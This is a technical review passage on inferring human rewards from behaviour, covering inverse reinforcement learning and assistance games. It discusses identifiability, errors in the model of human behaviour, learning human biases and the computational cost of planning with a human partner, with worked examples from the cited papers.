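The theorem applies to a robot that infers everything from behaviour and assumes nothing about the planner except that simpler explanations are more likely. It doesn't apply to a robot that assumes people are Boltzmann-rational, because that assumption rules out a person who reliably chooses what they hate.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because no observation of behaviour can establish them. They suspect that a few modest ones might be enough, with the rest learned from data. People constantly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and they often agree, so by the same theorem they must already share some normative assumptions.

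The result on simplicity also has limits. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the theorem to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as flipping a sign are short. Even in these languages, small differences in length may matter, though the true explanation need not be the shorter one. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less probable.

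Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but haven't proved, that the true explanation of a person's behaviour is more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently and that nobody has found a simple theory of human rationality. Even if the conjecture were false, the pair of planner and reward function with both signs flipped would still be about as simple as the true pair.

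A robot might also use evidence other than behaviour. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, since an answer is also behaviour, and even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. Looking at how someone reaches a decision is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet from Bob, an opponent who has been playing with great confidence. Her hand loses only if he holds two particular cards, which is unlikely. She may want his money and have calculated the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the cards. These rewards are exact negatives of each other and her action fits both, but the first calculation uses the cards and the second uses Bob's manner. An observer who could read her calculation and knew what its variables stood for could tell which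 she wanted, but nobody can reliably do this for a human brain.

### Watching people in several environments

Once designers have chosen a human model, they can reduce the remaining ambiguity about the person's rewards by changing the environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculate the size of this ambiguity for a close relative of the Boltzmann model. For example, a kitchen with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 rewards, one for each action in each state. The person's policy provides only 80 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 20 unknowns, one for how good it is for the person to be in each state. Designers can infer the sum of immediate and future reward from behaviour, but not how it divides between them.

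Cao and colleagues prove that observing someone act on the same reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines that reward up to a constant added to every step. The constant doesn't affect any choice. In the café example, an optimal person who goes straight to work at γ = 0.8 can't have the reward R₂. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same result in terms of two experts, so the robot could instead watch two people who want the same things.

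The method does not work for every pair of environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that it fails if the true reward can be shaped differently in each environment to give the same altered reward, which then fits the behaviour in both. Cao and colleagues also assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action. This excludes the slippery floor example, where the reward depends on where the person lands.

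The person must also understand each new environment, or the robot may mistake a false belief for a different wish. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show how much can depend on beliefs with the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows that the AI is trying to maximise good outcomes and has learned exactly how each treatment works in ordinary patients. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. The AI could have either of two internal models of the disease, since both fit everything the observer has seen. In one model, the new patients do well 20 per cent of the time with treatment A and 80 per cent with treatment B. In the other, they do well 80 per cent of the time with A and 40 per cent with B. The observer therefore can't predict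 which treatment the AI will choose, even though its goal is known and it acts optimally.

### Letting the learner choose the environment

Demonstrations take up people's time, so a robot should ask for them where they are most informative. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give the learner a fixed list of environments and let it choose where an expert demonstrates next. The learner first cycles through the list until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then chooses the environment that should reveal most about the parts of the reward it is least sure of.

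Villin and colleagues measure error as the largest loss of true reward, across the listed environments, when a robot plans with the learned reward. They prove that, after the initial cycling, their bound on this error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on the number of environments, although a longer list lengthens the initial cycling. An environment that isn't on the list adds further error if the task depends on parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations won't reduce this additional error.

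The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the learner knows how reliable the expert is. If the learner is wrong about the expert's reliability, the error grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short of the assumed behaviour.

The experiments used simulated experts. On 100 random mazes, a learner that chose its environments from the start, without first cycling through them, needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that simple cycling reached with 100. The proof covers only the version with the initial cycling phase, which caught up after about 60 demonstrations. In another experiment, the learners saw 100 demonstrations across ten varied environments and were then tested in 1,000 new environments. The greatest loss was 0.126 for the learner that chose from the start, 0.196 for simple cycling,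 and 0.244 for inverse reinforcement learning in a single environment. Choosing between environments brought no benefit when all those on the list were equivalent.

The learner often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any of the goals. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding. A person asked to demonstrate an impossible task might behave differently.

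In an assistance game, the robot's actions can change the environment. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) considers a human who walks to a target in a maze while the robot unlocks doors. The robot announces its policy at the start of each episode and the human plans a route in response, so each policy in effect gives the human a different maze. If the human always responds optimally, the robot can rule out every reward function under which any observed route would have been a mistake.

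Kleine Büning and colleagues show that the robot learns efficiently when its policies significantly affect what the human can do. A robot whose help barely changes the human's options will learn more slowly. The human also has to know the robot's policy in advance, which is easy to arrange with doors but harder with a robot that does many household jobs.

### Keeping every reward that fits

The *feasible reward set* contains every reward under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. A robot that keeps the whole set avoids committing to one reward too early. But people make mistakes, and a single mistake can remove the true reward from the set.

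*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) allows for mistakes by giving each demonstrator an upper limit, ε, on how far they fall short of optimal. The robot keeps the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but not enlarge it, and the true reward function stays in it as long as the limits are correct.

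Kim and colleagues also prove that a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if

ε < α / N

where N is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of time, discounted by γ, that the new one spends on pairs nobody has visited. If earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the new one spends a fifth of the time elsewhere, ε must be below 0.004. This is a strict requirement, though partly because Kim and colleagues scale the rewards to add up to 1 across all pairs, which makes each one small. The set may also shrink when the condition fails.

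The robot can recover the right rewards in two ways. If some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and their limits are small, the remaining error is small too. Otherwise, a varied group of poor demonstrators can be enough, provided that for every badly wrong reward, at least one demonstrator exposes it and has an almost exact limit, because a loose limit would not rule out the wrong reward.

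Kim and colleagues tested the second case on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the average error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The error of a standard method, which fits one reward to all the demonstrations together, fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. With 20 demonstrators, 19 walk past any given shortcut, so the reward fitted by the standard method tends to favour walking past it.

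Researchers trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems, using five simulated demonstrators who could each use one of five tools correctly. The model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The standard method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

Limits on how far demonstrators fall short of optimal are assumptions about human rationality of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary. A sufficiently strict limit excludes the theory that someone who makes coffee competently hates coffee, because under that reward they would be doing very badly. It can't exclude a reward that is the same for everything, because every action is then optimal. Kim and colleagues therefore choose, from the rewards the limits allow, the one that most favours the demonstrators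 over a policy known to be bad. When the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them, but limits that are too tight will exclude the true reward.

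## Errors in the model of human behaviour

Kim and colleagues assume only limits on how far each demonstrator may fall short of optimal behaviour. Most methods assume far more, namely a formula for the probability of every action given every goal. Nobody has an accurate formula for a real person, so in practice the human model always contains some error. Researchers disagree about whether small errors in the model lead only to small errors in the inferred reward. If they do, designers could keep improving the model to make the inferred reward more accurate.

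### What the standard models leave out

Most IRL algorithms use one of three human models, according to Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An *optimal* person takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational person takes better actions more often, with reliability β. A *maximum causal entropy* person acts to maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α · H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

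where H is the entropy of the person's choice, which is higher the more evenly they spread it over the available actions, and α is the weight they give to it.

The Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models can predict different behaviour, although they sound alike. A Boltzmann-rational person compares actions as though they would choose perfectly from then on, whereas a maximum causal entropy person also values having many options later. Suppose the left cupboard holds one coffee worth 1 and the right cupboard holds ten coffees worth 0.9 each. With α and β both equal to 1 and no discounting, the Boltzmann-rational person opens the right cupboard a little under half the time, and the maximum causal entropy person opens it 90 per cent of the time.

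The optimal model leaves out mistakes. The other two treat mistakes as random, so they leave out habits that push a person's choices in the same direction every time. All three usually assume that the person knows what their actions will do, is indifferent to risk, and discounts the future by the same factor at every step. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives a familiar counterexample to the last assumption. People typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the 30 days are up, some of them take the $100 rather than wait another day, which nobody with a constant discount factor would do.

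### How impatience can look like a preference

Suppose someone leaving work can buy coffee at a kiosk 2 minutes away or a café 12 minutes away. The kiosk's coffee is worth 1 to them and the café's is worth 3. A robot knows the first value and has to infer the second. It correctly assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 5, and it also assumes that they discount by a factor of 0.98 per minute. The table shows the value the robot infers, after watching for a very long time, if the person is less patient than it assumes.

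| Person's true discount factor | How often they go to the café | Inferred value of the café's coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 99.9% | 3.0 |
| 0.97 | 99.7% | 2.7 |
| 0.95 | 97% | 2.1 |
| 0.90 | 55% | 1.3 |
| 0.85 | 19% | 0.8 |

In the last row, the robot concludes that the person likes the kiosk's coffee better. If it later offers to fetch a cup, and both trips would take it equally long, it will go to the wrong place. The wrong model fits the person's choices perfectly, so the robot has no sign of its mistake.

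### When one model tolerates another

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) set out a general way to study such errors. They treat a human model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. Let f be the robot's model and g the function that describes how the person really behaves. The person has the reward R*, and the robot observes the policy g(R*) and infers some reward R for which f(R) = g(R*). In the coffee example, f and g differ only in the discount factor.

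Skalse and Abate call f *ε-robust to misspecification with g* if four conditions hold:

- whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart, so whatever the robot infers is close to the truth;
- whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two rewards are also at most ε apart, so the robot would do as well if its model were correct;
- g never produces a policy that f could not produce from some reward, so the robot never sees behaviour it considers impossible;
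- f and g are not the same function.

The definition needs a measure of the distance between two rewards, which should be small only when a robot could safely use one in place of the other. The Euclidean length of their difference can be badly misleading. A reward of 0.01 for coffee and −0.01 for tea is very close to a reward of −0.01 for coffee and 0.01 for tea, but the two rank the drinks in opposite orders, and the robot acts on the ranking. Multiplying every reward by 100 puts the new reward far from the old one, even though it changes none of an optimal person's choices.

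Skalse and Abate therefore compare two reward functions using a measure called STARC. It first removes potential shaping, and any shifting of reward between an action's possible outcomes, by replacing each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only in these ways. It then rescales both results to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. The STARC distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It is 0.5 if one prefers some policies to others and the other ranks all policies equally. A small distance also guarantees that a robot acting on one reward function loses little according to the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

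Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which errors in the model of human behaviour still leave the robot with exactly the right set of best policies, or exactly the right ranking of all policies.

| Human model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None (the ranking is ambiguous even without errors) |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
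| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong α |

The Boltzmann-rational model is the least sensitive to error. With unlimited data, a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards. For example, a robot that assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1 infers rewards half as large as they should be, but still ranks them correctly. Impatience, however, breaks the condition in the middle column of the coffee table, because the person in the last row usually goes elsewhere even though the café is the better choice by the robot's own discounting.

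### Small errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate prove three discouraging theorems about errors that look minor. One concerns small changes in the observed policy, which arise whenever a robot estimates a policy from a limited number of observations. They show that if a human model is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the reward only slightly changes the policy, then no limit on the size of the change in the observed policy, however strict, guarantees an inferred reward within ε of the truth, for any ε below 1. The theorem applies to both the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, since both are continuous.

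Suppose someone chooses coffee over tea 50.1 per cent of the time. If the robot measures this as 49.9 per cent, it infers the opposite preference. Ruling out very small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a reward can consist almost entirely of large amounts that cancel out, as in potential shaping, so that only a tiny remainder affects the person's choices.

This theorem is less of a concern when a person's behaviour looks nearly random because they are almost indifferent, since they lose little if the robot gets their preference backwards. However, behaviour also looks nearly random when someone cares a great deal but chooses unreliably, and that person loses a lot from the same mistake.

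The theorem about discounting applies to any model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, which includes all three standard ones. If the robot's discount factor γ₁ differs at all from the person's factor γ₂, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5 in any environment where actions make a difference. The proof uses shaped rewards that the robot can't tell apart. As in the walk to work, shaping that cancels under one discount factor doesn't quite cancel under another. If the shaping attaches an amount x to one state, the value of going there changes by (γ₁ − γ₂)x, and x can be as large as you like. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of human discounting vary widely, so a designer is unlikely to choose exactly the right factor.

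A similar theorem covers wrong *dynamics*, where the robot is mistaken about what the person expects their actions to do. Suppose an action has two outcomes, worth 50 and −50. Its expected value is 0 if they are equally likely, but 1 if the first has a 51 per cent chance. Scaling up the two values widens this gap without limit. Again, no guarantee holds for any ε below 0.5, even if the robot is wrong about only one action in one state.

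These are worst-case results, and a single bad pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. In the coffee example, where the rewards are ordinary, a discount factor that is off by 0.01 lowers the estimate only from 3.0 to 2.7. Skalse and Abate suggest that designers might avoid these results by limiting the rewards the robot considers. For instance, if a person cares about only one particular step, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. But a smaller set of rewards could exclude the one that matches what the person wants.

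### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more optimistic conclusion. Let θ* be the true reward parameters, θ̃ the ones the robot infers, π* the person's policy and π̃ the robot's model of it. They prove that, on average over the data the robot might see,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL( π* ‖ π̃ ) ]

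KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts another and is zero when they match. The average on the right is over the states the person visits. Halving the human model's average divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

The result requires *strong log-concavity*. If you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least c. An action that becomes less likely as θ rises therefore can't become more likely again as θ rises further. This condition can fail, even though it seems natural that making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make a chocolate lover choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found an exception on a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6.

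Hong and colleagues also show that, without the condition, when actions vary continuously, the reward a robot infers can be wrong by a large part of the possible range even if the person's behaviour almost exactly matches the robot's model. In their constructed example, the person's bias occurs at precisely the actions the robot observes, which they consider unlikely in practice.

For impatience, the divergence is provably at most proportional to the error in the discount factor. This bound is very loose, though. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it is 500, far too high to be useful.

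The experimental results are more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1, and each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in an unintended direction. Some of the simulated people were impatient, and others underestimated that chance. In both cases, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew less than proportionally with the error in the human model.

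Hong and colleagues then collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, and gave the robot a series of human models ranging from near-optimal play to that imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the robot inferred the pad's location.

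Skalse and Abate make three criticisms of the work by Hong and colleagues. It measures error by Euclidean distance, so it would count the reversal of a slight preference as a small mistake. It assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. It also doesn't establish whether strong log-concavity normally holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge all three limitations, and warn that someone who relied on the result when strong log-concavity fails could make catastrophic errors without knowing it.

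The two sets of theorems are compatible. If two values of θ led to the same behaviour, strong log-concavity would make every action more likely at the value halfway between them, which is impossible because probabilities add up to 1. Strong log-concavity therefore rules out the indistinguishable pairs that Skalse and Abate's proofs about discounting and dynamics depend on. Hong and colleagues' experiments also left only one number unknown, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. Their optimism is therefore best supported for robots that infer a few well-chosen quantities. A robot that considers a wider range of possible goals is less likely to leave out the right one, but an error in its model of the human can do more damage.

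### Options the person never had

An action is evidence of a preference only when compared with what else the person could have done, so a model of human behaviour also needs a list of the person's options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

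Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes through four grids with lava and a goal. They gave the robot a wrong list of the routes available to the person, and compared the reward it earned with what it would have earned using the right list. Each row of the table averages 24 trials, and a negative loss means the robot earned more with the wrong list.

| Robot's list compared with the person's | Who had the best route | Average loss |
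|---|---|---|
| Shorter | Both | 0.04 |
| Longer | Both | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Both | −0.001 |
| Longer | Robot's list only | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | Robot's list only | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did not change how well the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. These can happen when all the person's routes are bad and they choose the least bad one. If the robot's list of the person's options omits the worse routes and includes better ones that the person never had, the person's choice looks like the worst available, and the robot infers that they want to take a long route through lava.

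The first two rows cancel out because swapping the lists turns a loss into an equal gain if the person would choose the same route from either list. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list, because this makes the harmless errors more likely and the disastrous ones less likely.

The lists were mostly random, unlike real human limitations. In another test, the simulated person took the word "goal" to mean the end of the route, so it never considered a route that avoided the lava by stopping elsewhere. This small misunderstanding caused a loss of 0.666.

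### Learning people's biases, or knowing them

Designers could write a more realistic human model by hand, but assuming the wrong bias can be as bad as assuming none. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because the estimate was too optimistic. A machine that instead attributes the behaviour to a weakness for short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

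Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead. Because nobody can infer both a planner and a reward from behaviour alone, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed that either the robot knows the person's reward in some of those tasks or the person is close to optimal.

Their method uses a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. When the rewards for some tasks are known, they first train the network to reproduce the person's behaviour in those tasks. They then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward for each new task until the network's output matches what the person did. When no rewards are known, they start with a network that plans roughly optimally and adjust it together with the rewards.

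The demonstrators were simulated people on small navigation grids. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some took long detours to avoid them, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some could see only a few steps ahead. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network was a less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss in performance was far larger than the gain from learning the biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, designers would need to combine data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

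Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a robot with the correct model of a person's irrationality sometimes infers the reward better than it would from a rational person. For example, a rational walker takes the short path past a puddle whether they dislike puddles slightly or not at all. A walker known to exaggerate small risks goes around the puddle only if they dislike it, so the robot can tell from their route whether they do.

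Chan, Critch and Dragan also tested a robot that ignores the bias and assumes a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10. On randomly generated decision problems and in a driving simulation, this assumption did much more harm than the irrationality itself. They illustrate the reason with a person who plans at most four steps ahead and so walks to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further off. The robot infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

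### People who are still learning what they like

All these models assume that the person already knows their own reward, but someone who has never eaten durian has to try it to find out whether they like it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a *bandit* problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The person learns the payoff of each choice. The robot has to help them earn as much as possible while seeing only what they chose.

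One person may do better than another alone but worse with a robot's help. Suppose one café serves good coffee 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and the robot watches a person choose between them for a long time before taking over. Anna returns to a café after a good cup and switches after a bad one. Ben tries each café three times and then always goes to whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie.

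On their own, Anna gets good coffee 68 per cent of the time in the long run and Ben 77 per cent. But each of Anna's visits shows the robot whether her previous cup was good, so it can work out which café is better and raise her rate to 80 per cent. Ben's behaviour shows only which café he concluded was better. If he was misled by bad luck in his first six cups, the robot will repeat his mistake, so his average stays at 77 per cent. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude from their theory and proof-of-concept experiments that a person can gain more from assistance by behaving in a way that communicates the rewards they have observed.

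In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (May 2026) ask how much an observer can learn about the preferences of a person who is still learning. They first consider a *no-regret* learner, whose average shortfall compared with always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can do almost as well as the learner by predicting that the learner's last choice is best. Over T rounds, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 + f(T), where f(T) is an upper bound on the learner's total shortfall.

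Someone who always orders coffee never shows how much they like the other drinks, so a robot watching them can't count on learning this. Whatever method the robot uses to estimate rewards, there is a human learner for whom its total error grows in proportion to T, the number of rounds observed. This matters when the café runs out of coffee and the robot has to choose another drink.

A second kind of learner acts Boltzmann-rationally on an estimate of the reward that gradually becomes accurate. This person still orders the other drinks occasionally, so the observer can infer the drinks' relative values from how often each is ordered. If the person orders coffee 60 per cent of the time, tea 30 per cent and cocoa 10 per cent, and β = 1, coffee is worth ln(60/30) = 0.69 more than tea, and tea is worth ln(30/10) = 1.10 more than cocoa. The person's early experiments distort these figures at first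 but matter less over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total error grows like √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the average error per round falls towards zero. The guarantee is weaker when the person rarely chooses some options.

In this theory, the observer needs to know β, and β stays constant. A constant β is a doubtful assumption when the person is also becoming more skilled. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) let β rise with skill when they trained a drone-racing coach in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, and they tested the coach in a study with 33 people. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also limit the observer to watching, and leave open how much more it could learn by acting, as the robot does in Chan and colleagues' bandit problem.

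## The computational cost of solving assistance games

Designers who have a complete set of goals and an accurate model of the human still have to calculate what the robot should do. This takes a lot of computation, mainly because the human and the robot know different things.

### Two players with different information

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size, n. The work of solving an MDP, where a single player sees the whole state, grows like a power of n, such as n². Exact methods for solving a POMDP, where part of the state is hidden, take exponential time in the worst case, such as 2ⁿ, and a fast method probably doesn't exist.

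*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) examines *decentralised POMDPs*, in which two or more players share one reward, but each receives different observations and has to act on those alone. It proves that finding the best policies for a limited number of steps is *NEXP-complete*, which means that it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No method can solve every decentralised POMDP of this kind in polynomial time, and the best possible method most likely needs doubly exponential time, such as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem. For n = 5, n² is 25, 2ⁿ is 32 and 2 to the power of 2ⁿ is about 4.3 billion.

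A single player in a POMDP can condense everything it has seen into one probability distribution and plan from that. But if two robots with separate sensors are pushing a box, the right push for one depends on what the other has seen and will do as a result. No single distribution that both robots know contains this information.

Bernstein and colleagues' proof uses a puzzle about tiling a floor, which specifies the types of tile, which types may lie next to each other, and the size of the floor. Just 20 binary digits can specify a floor with a million squares on each side. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each player, who must name a tile for it. The players lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, or if the squares are neighbours and the tiles break the rules. One player who saw both squares could name two compatible tiles, but two players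 who each see only one can be sure of losing nothing only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole floor, which has a trillion squares.

Many practical problems have more structure than this. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies classes of shared-reward problems whose difficulty ranges from NEXP to polynomial time, depending on factors such as whether one player's actions affect what happens to the other. Letting the players communicate did not change the worst-case difficulty of any class studied.

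### How a coordinator simplifies the game

In an assistance game, both players see the state and each other's actions, and the only private information is θ. This structure let Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to an ordinary POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states.

The proof introduces a coordinator who sees everything that both players see but doesn't know θ. Before each move, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "open the left cupboard if you want coffee and the right one if you want tea". The human applies the rule privately. The coordinator is then the only decision-maker, and its problem is a POMDP.

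A kitchen with 20 states and three possible drinks gives the coordinator 60 hidden states. In a general two-player problem, the hidden state would also have to include everything each player had privately observed. If each player received one of five observations at every step, each could have almost 10 million possible observation histories after ten steps.

The reduction has a price, which is that the coordinator must choose a complete rule for the human at every step. A rule assigns an action to each possible goal, so there are |Aᴴ| to the power of |Θ| rules, where |Aᴴ| is the number of human actions. Each rule can go with any robot action, so the total number of choices is

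|Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ|

The theorem keeps the number of hidden states manageable, but the number of choices grows exponentially with the number of goals. If the human and the robot have three actions each, there are 27 choices for two goals and 2,187 for six. For the 226 folders in Fern and colleagues' office assistant, the number would have 109 digits.

### Planning for the human one goal at a time

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) presents a method that avoids listing the rules. It changes the *Bellman update*, the step in which a planner calculates the value of acting now from the values it has already calculated for later.

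The planner compares *conditional plans* for the robot. A plan σ consists of an action aᴿ to take now and, for every action aᴴ the human might take, a follow-up plan v(aᴴ). For each plan, the planner stores α_σ(s), the reward to expect from following σ when the hidden state is s. Here s includes both the state of the world and θ. The modified update works as follows:

1. The planner starts at the end of the game and works backwards, so it already has the values of all the follow-up plans.
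2. For each plan σ and hidden state s, it calculates the future value to the human of each possible action:

   Q_H(s, aᴴ, σ) = Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′)

   where the sum runs over every next state s′, and T gives its probability.
3. It assumes that the human takes the best of these actions, and stores

   α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max Q_H(s, aᴴ, σ)

   where the maximum is over the human's actions.
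4. It discards plans that can't be part of the best policy, then moves one step earlier. At the start of the game, it picks the plan with the highest average value under the robot's prior belief.

Suppose the robot plans to wait for one turn, then make coffee if the human opens the left cupboard and tea otherwise. The table gives made-up values of Q_H for this plan.

| The human wants | Opens left cupboard, gets coffee | Opens right cupboard, gets tea | Waits, gets tea |
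|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Tea | 1 | 8 | 7 |

The coordinator would have to try nine rules for the human. The modified update takes the largest number in each row. If coffee and tea are equally likely, and nothing is earned or discounted on the first turn, the plan is worth (10 + 8)/2 = 9.

Both methods give the same answer, because the value of the plan is an average over the rows, and what a coffee drinker does has no effect on the value in the tea drinker's row. In symbols, with δ for a rule and b for the robot's belief,

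max over δ of Σ b(θ) · Q_H(θ, δ(θ)) = Σ b(θ) · max over a of Q_H(θ, a)

The planner can solve the human's side of the problem one goal at a time because the human knows θ. The robot has to choose one plan for all the goals, so its side can't be split up this way. With six goals and three human actions, the planner compares 18 numbers instead of 729 rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the final policy is still optimal and that each backward step needs less time and memory, by a factor on the order of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

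The update also allows for human mistakes. The original reduction gives the robot the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational. In the modified update, designers can replace the maximum with an average over the human's actions, weighted by how likely each one is:

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · Σ π_H(aᴴ | Q_H) · Q_H(s, aᴴ, σ)

The weights π_H can come from the Boltzmann formula or any other model in which choices depend on these values, but the designers still have to choose the right one.

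### The cooking experiments

Malik and colleagues tested the update on a game in which a human and a robot prepare a meal together. In each turn, each player can prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. They earn 1 if they make the recipe the human wanted and 0 otherwise. The robot initially treats all the recipes as equally likely. The table shows the time needed to find the optimal robot policy when there are two ingredients, which gives each player three actions.

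| Possible recipes | Choices per step in the original reduction | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding a third recipe tripled the number of choices but made the standard method almost 90 times slower. The time grows so steeply because a plan needs a follow-up for each of the human's three actions. A planner with 27 choices per step therefore has 27 one-step plans, 531,441 two-step plans and about 4 × 10¹⁸ three-step plans, before it discards any. With four or more recipes, the standard method used up the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory.

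Adding ingredients made the problem harder for both methods than adding recipes did, since each ingredient gives both players another action. With three ingredients, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

Exact methods are too slow for larger games, so Malik and colleagues also adapted two approximate ones. *Point-based value iteration* calculates values for only a sample of the robot's possible beliefs. Given an hour, the standard and modified versions both found the best policy with three or four ingredients. The modified version also found it with five, six and seven, but the standard version's policy for five had a value of zero.

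*Monte Carlo tree search* simulates many random continuations of the game and concentrates on the promising ones. It works well with many states but badly with many choices. With six ingredients and two recipes, the original reduction has 343 choices at each step, while the modified update has seven. Within 30,000 simulations, only the modified version solved the games with six or seven ingredients. With four ingredients and four recipes, it scored 0.63 on average, compared with 0.43 for ordinary tree search and 0.51 for a version designed for teams that share all their observations. The scores varied a lot between runs, so these differences are less clear than those in the exact timings.

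The largest cooking games had about 10 billion states, but the method was still slow when turns became more complicated. In another test, a human and a Mars rover took turns driving the rover around a grid of 25 squares with four rocks, and only the human knew how valuable each type of rock was. When the rover could move more than one square per turn, the other two tree searches ran out of memory almost immediately. The modified version found the optimal policy for turns of two squares each, but took up to two hours.

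### What remains hard

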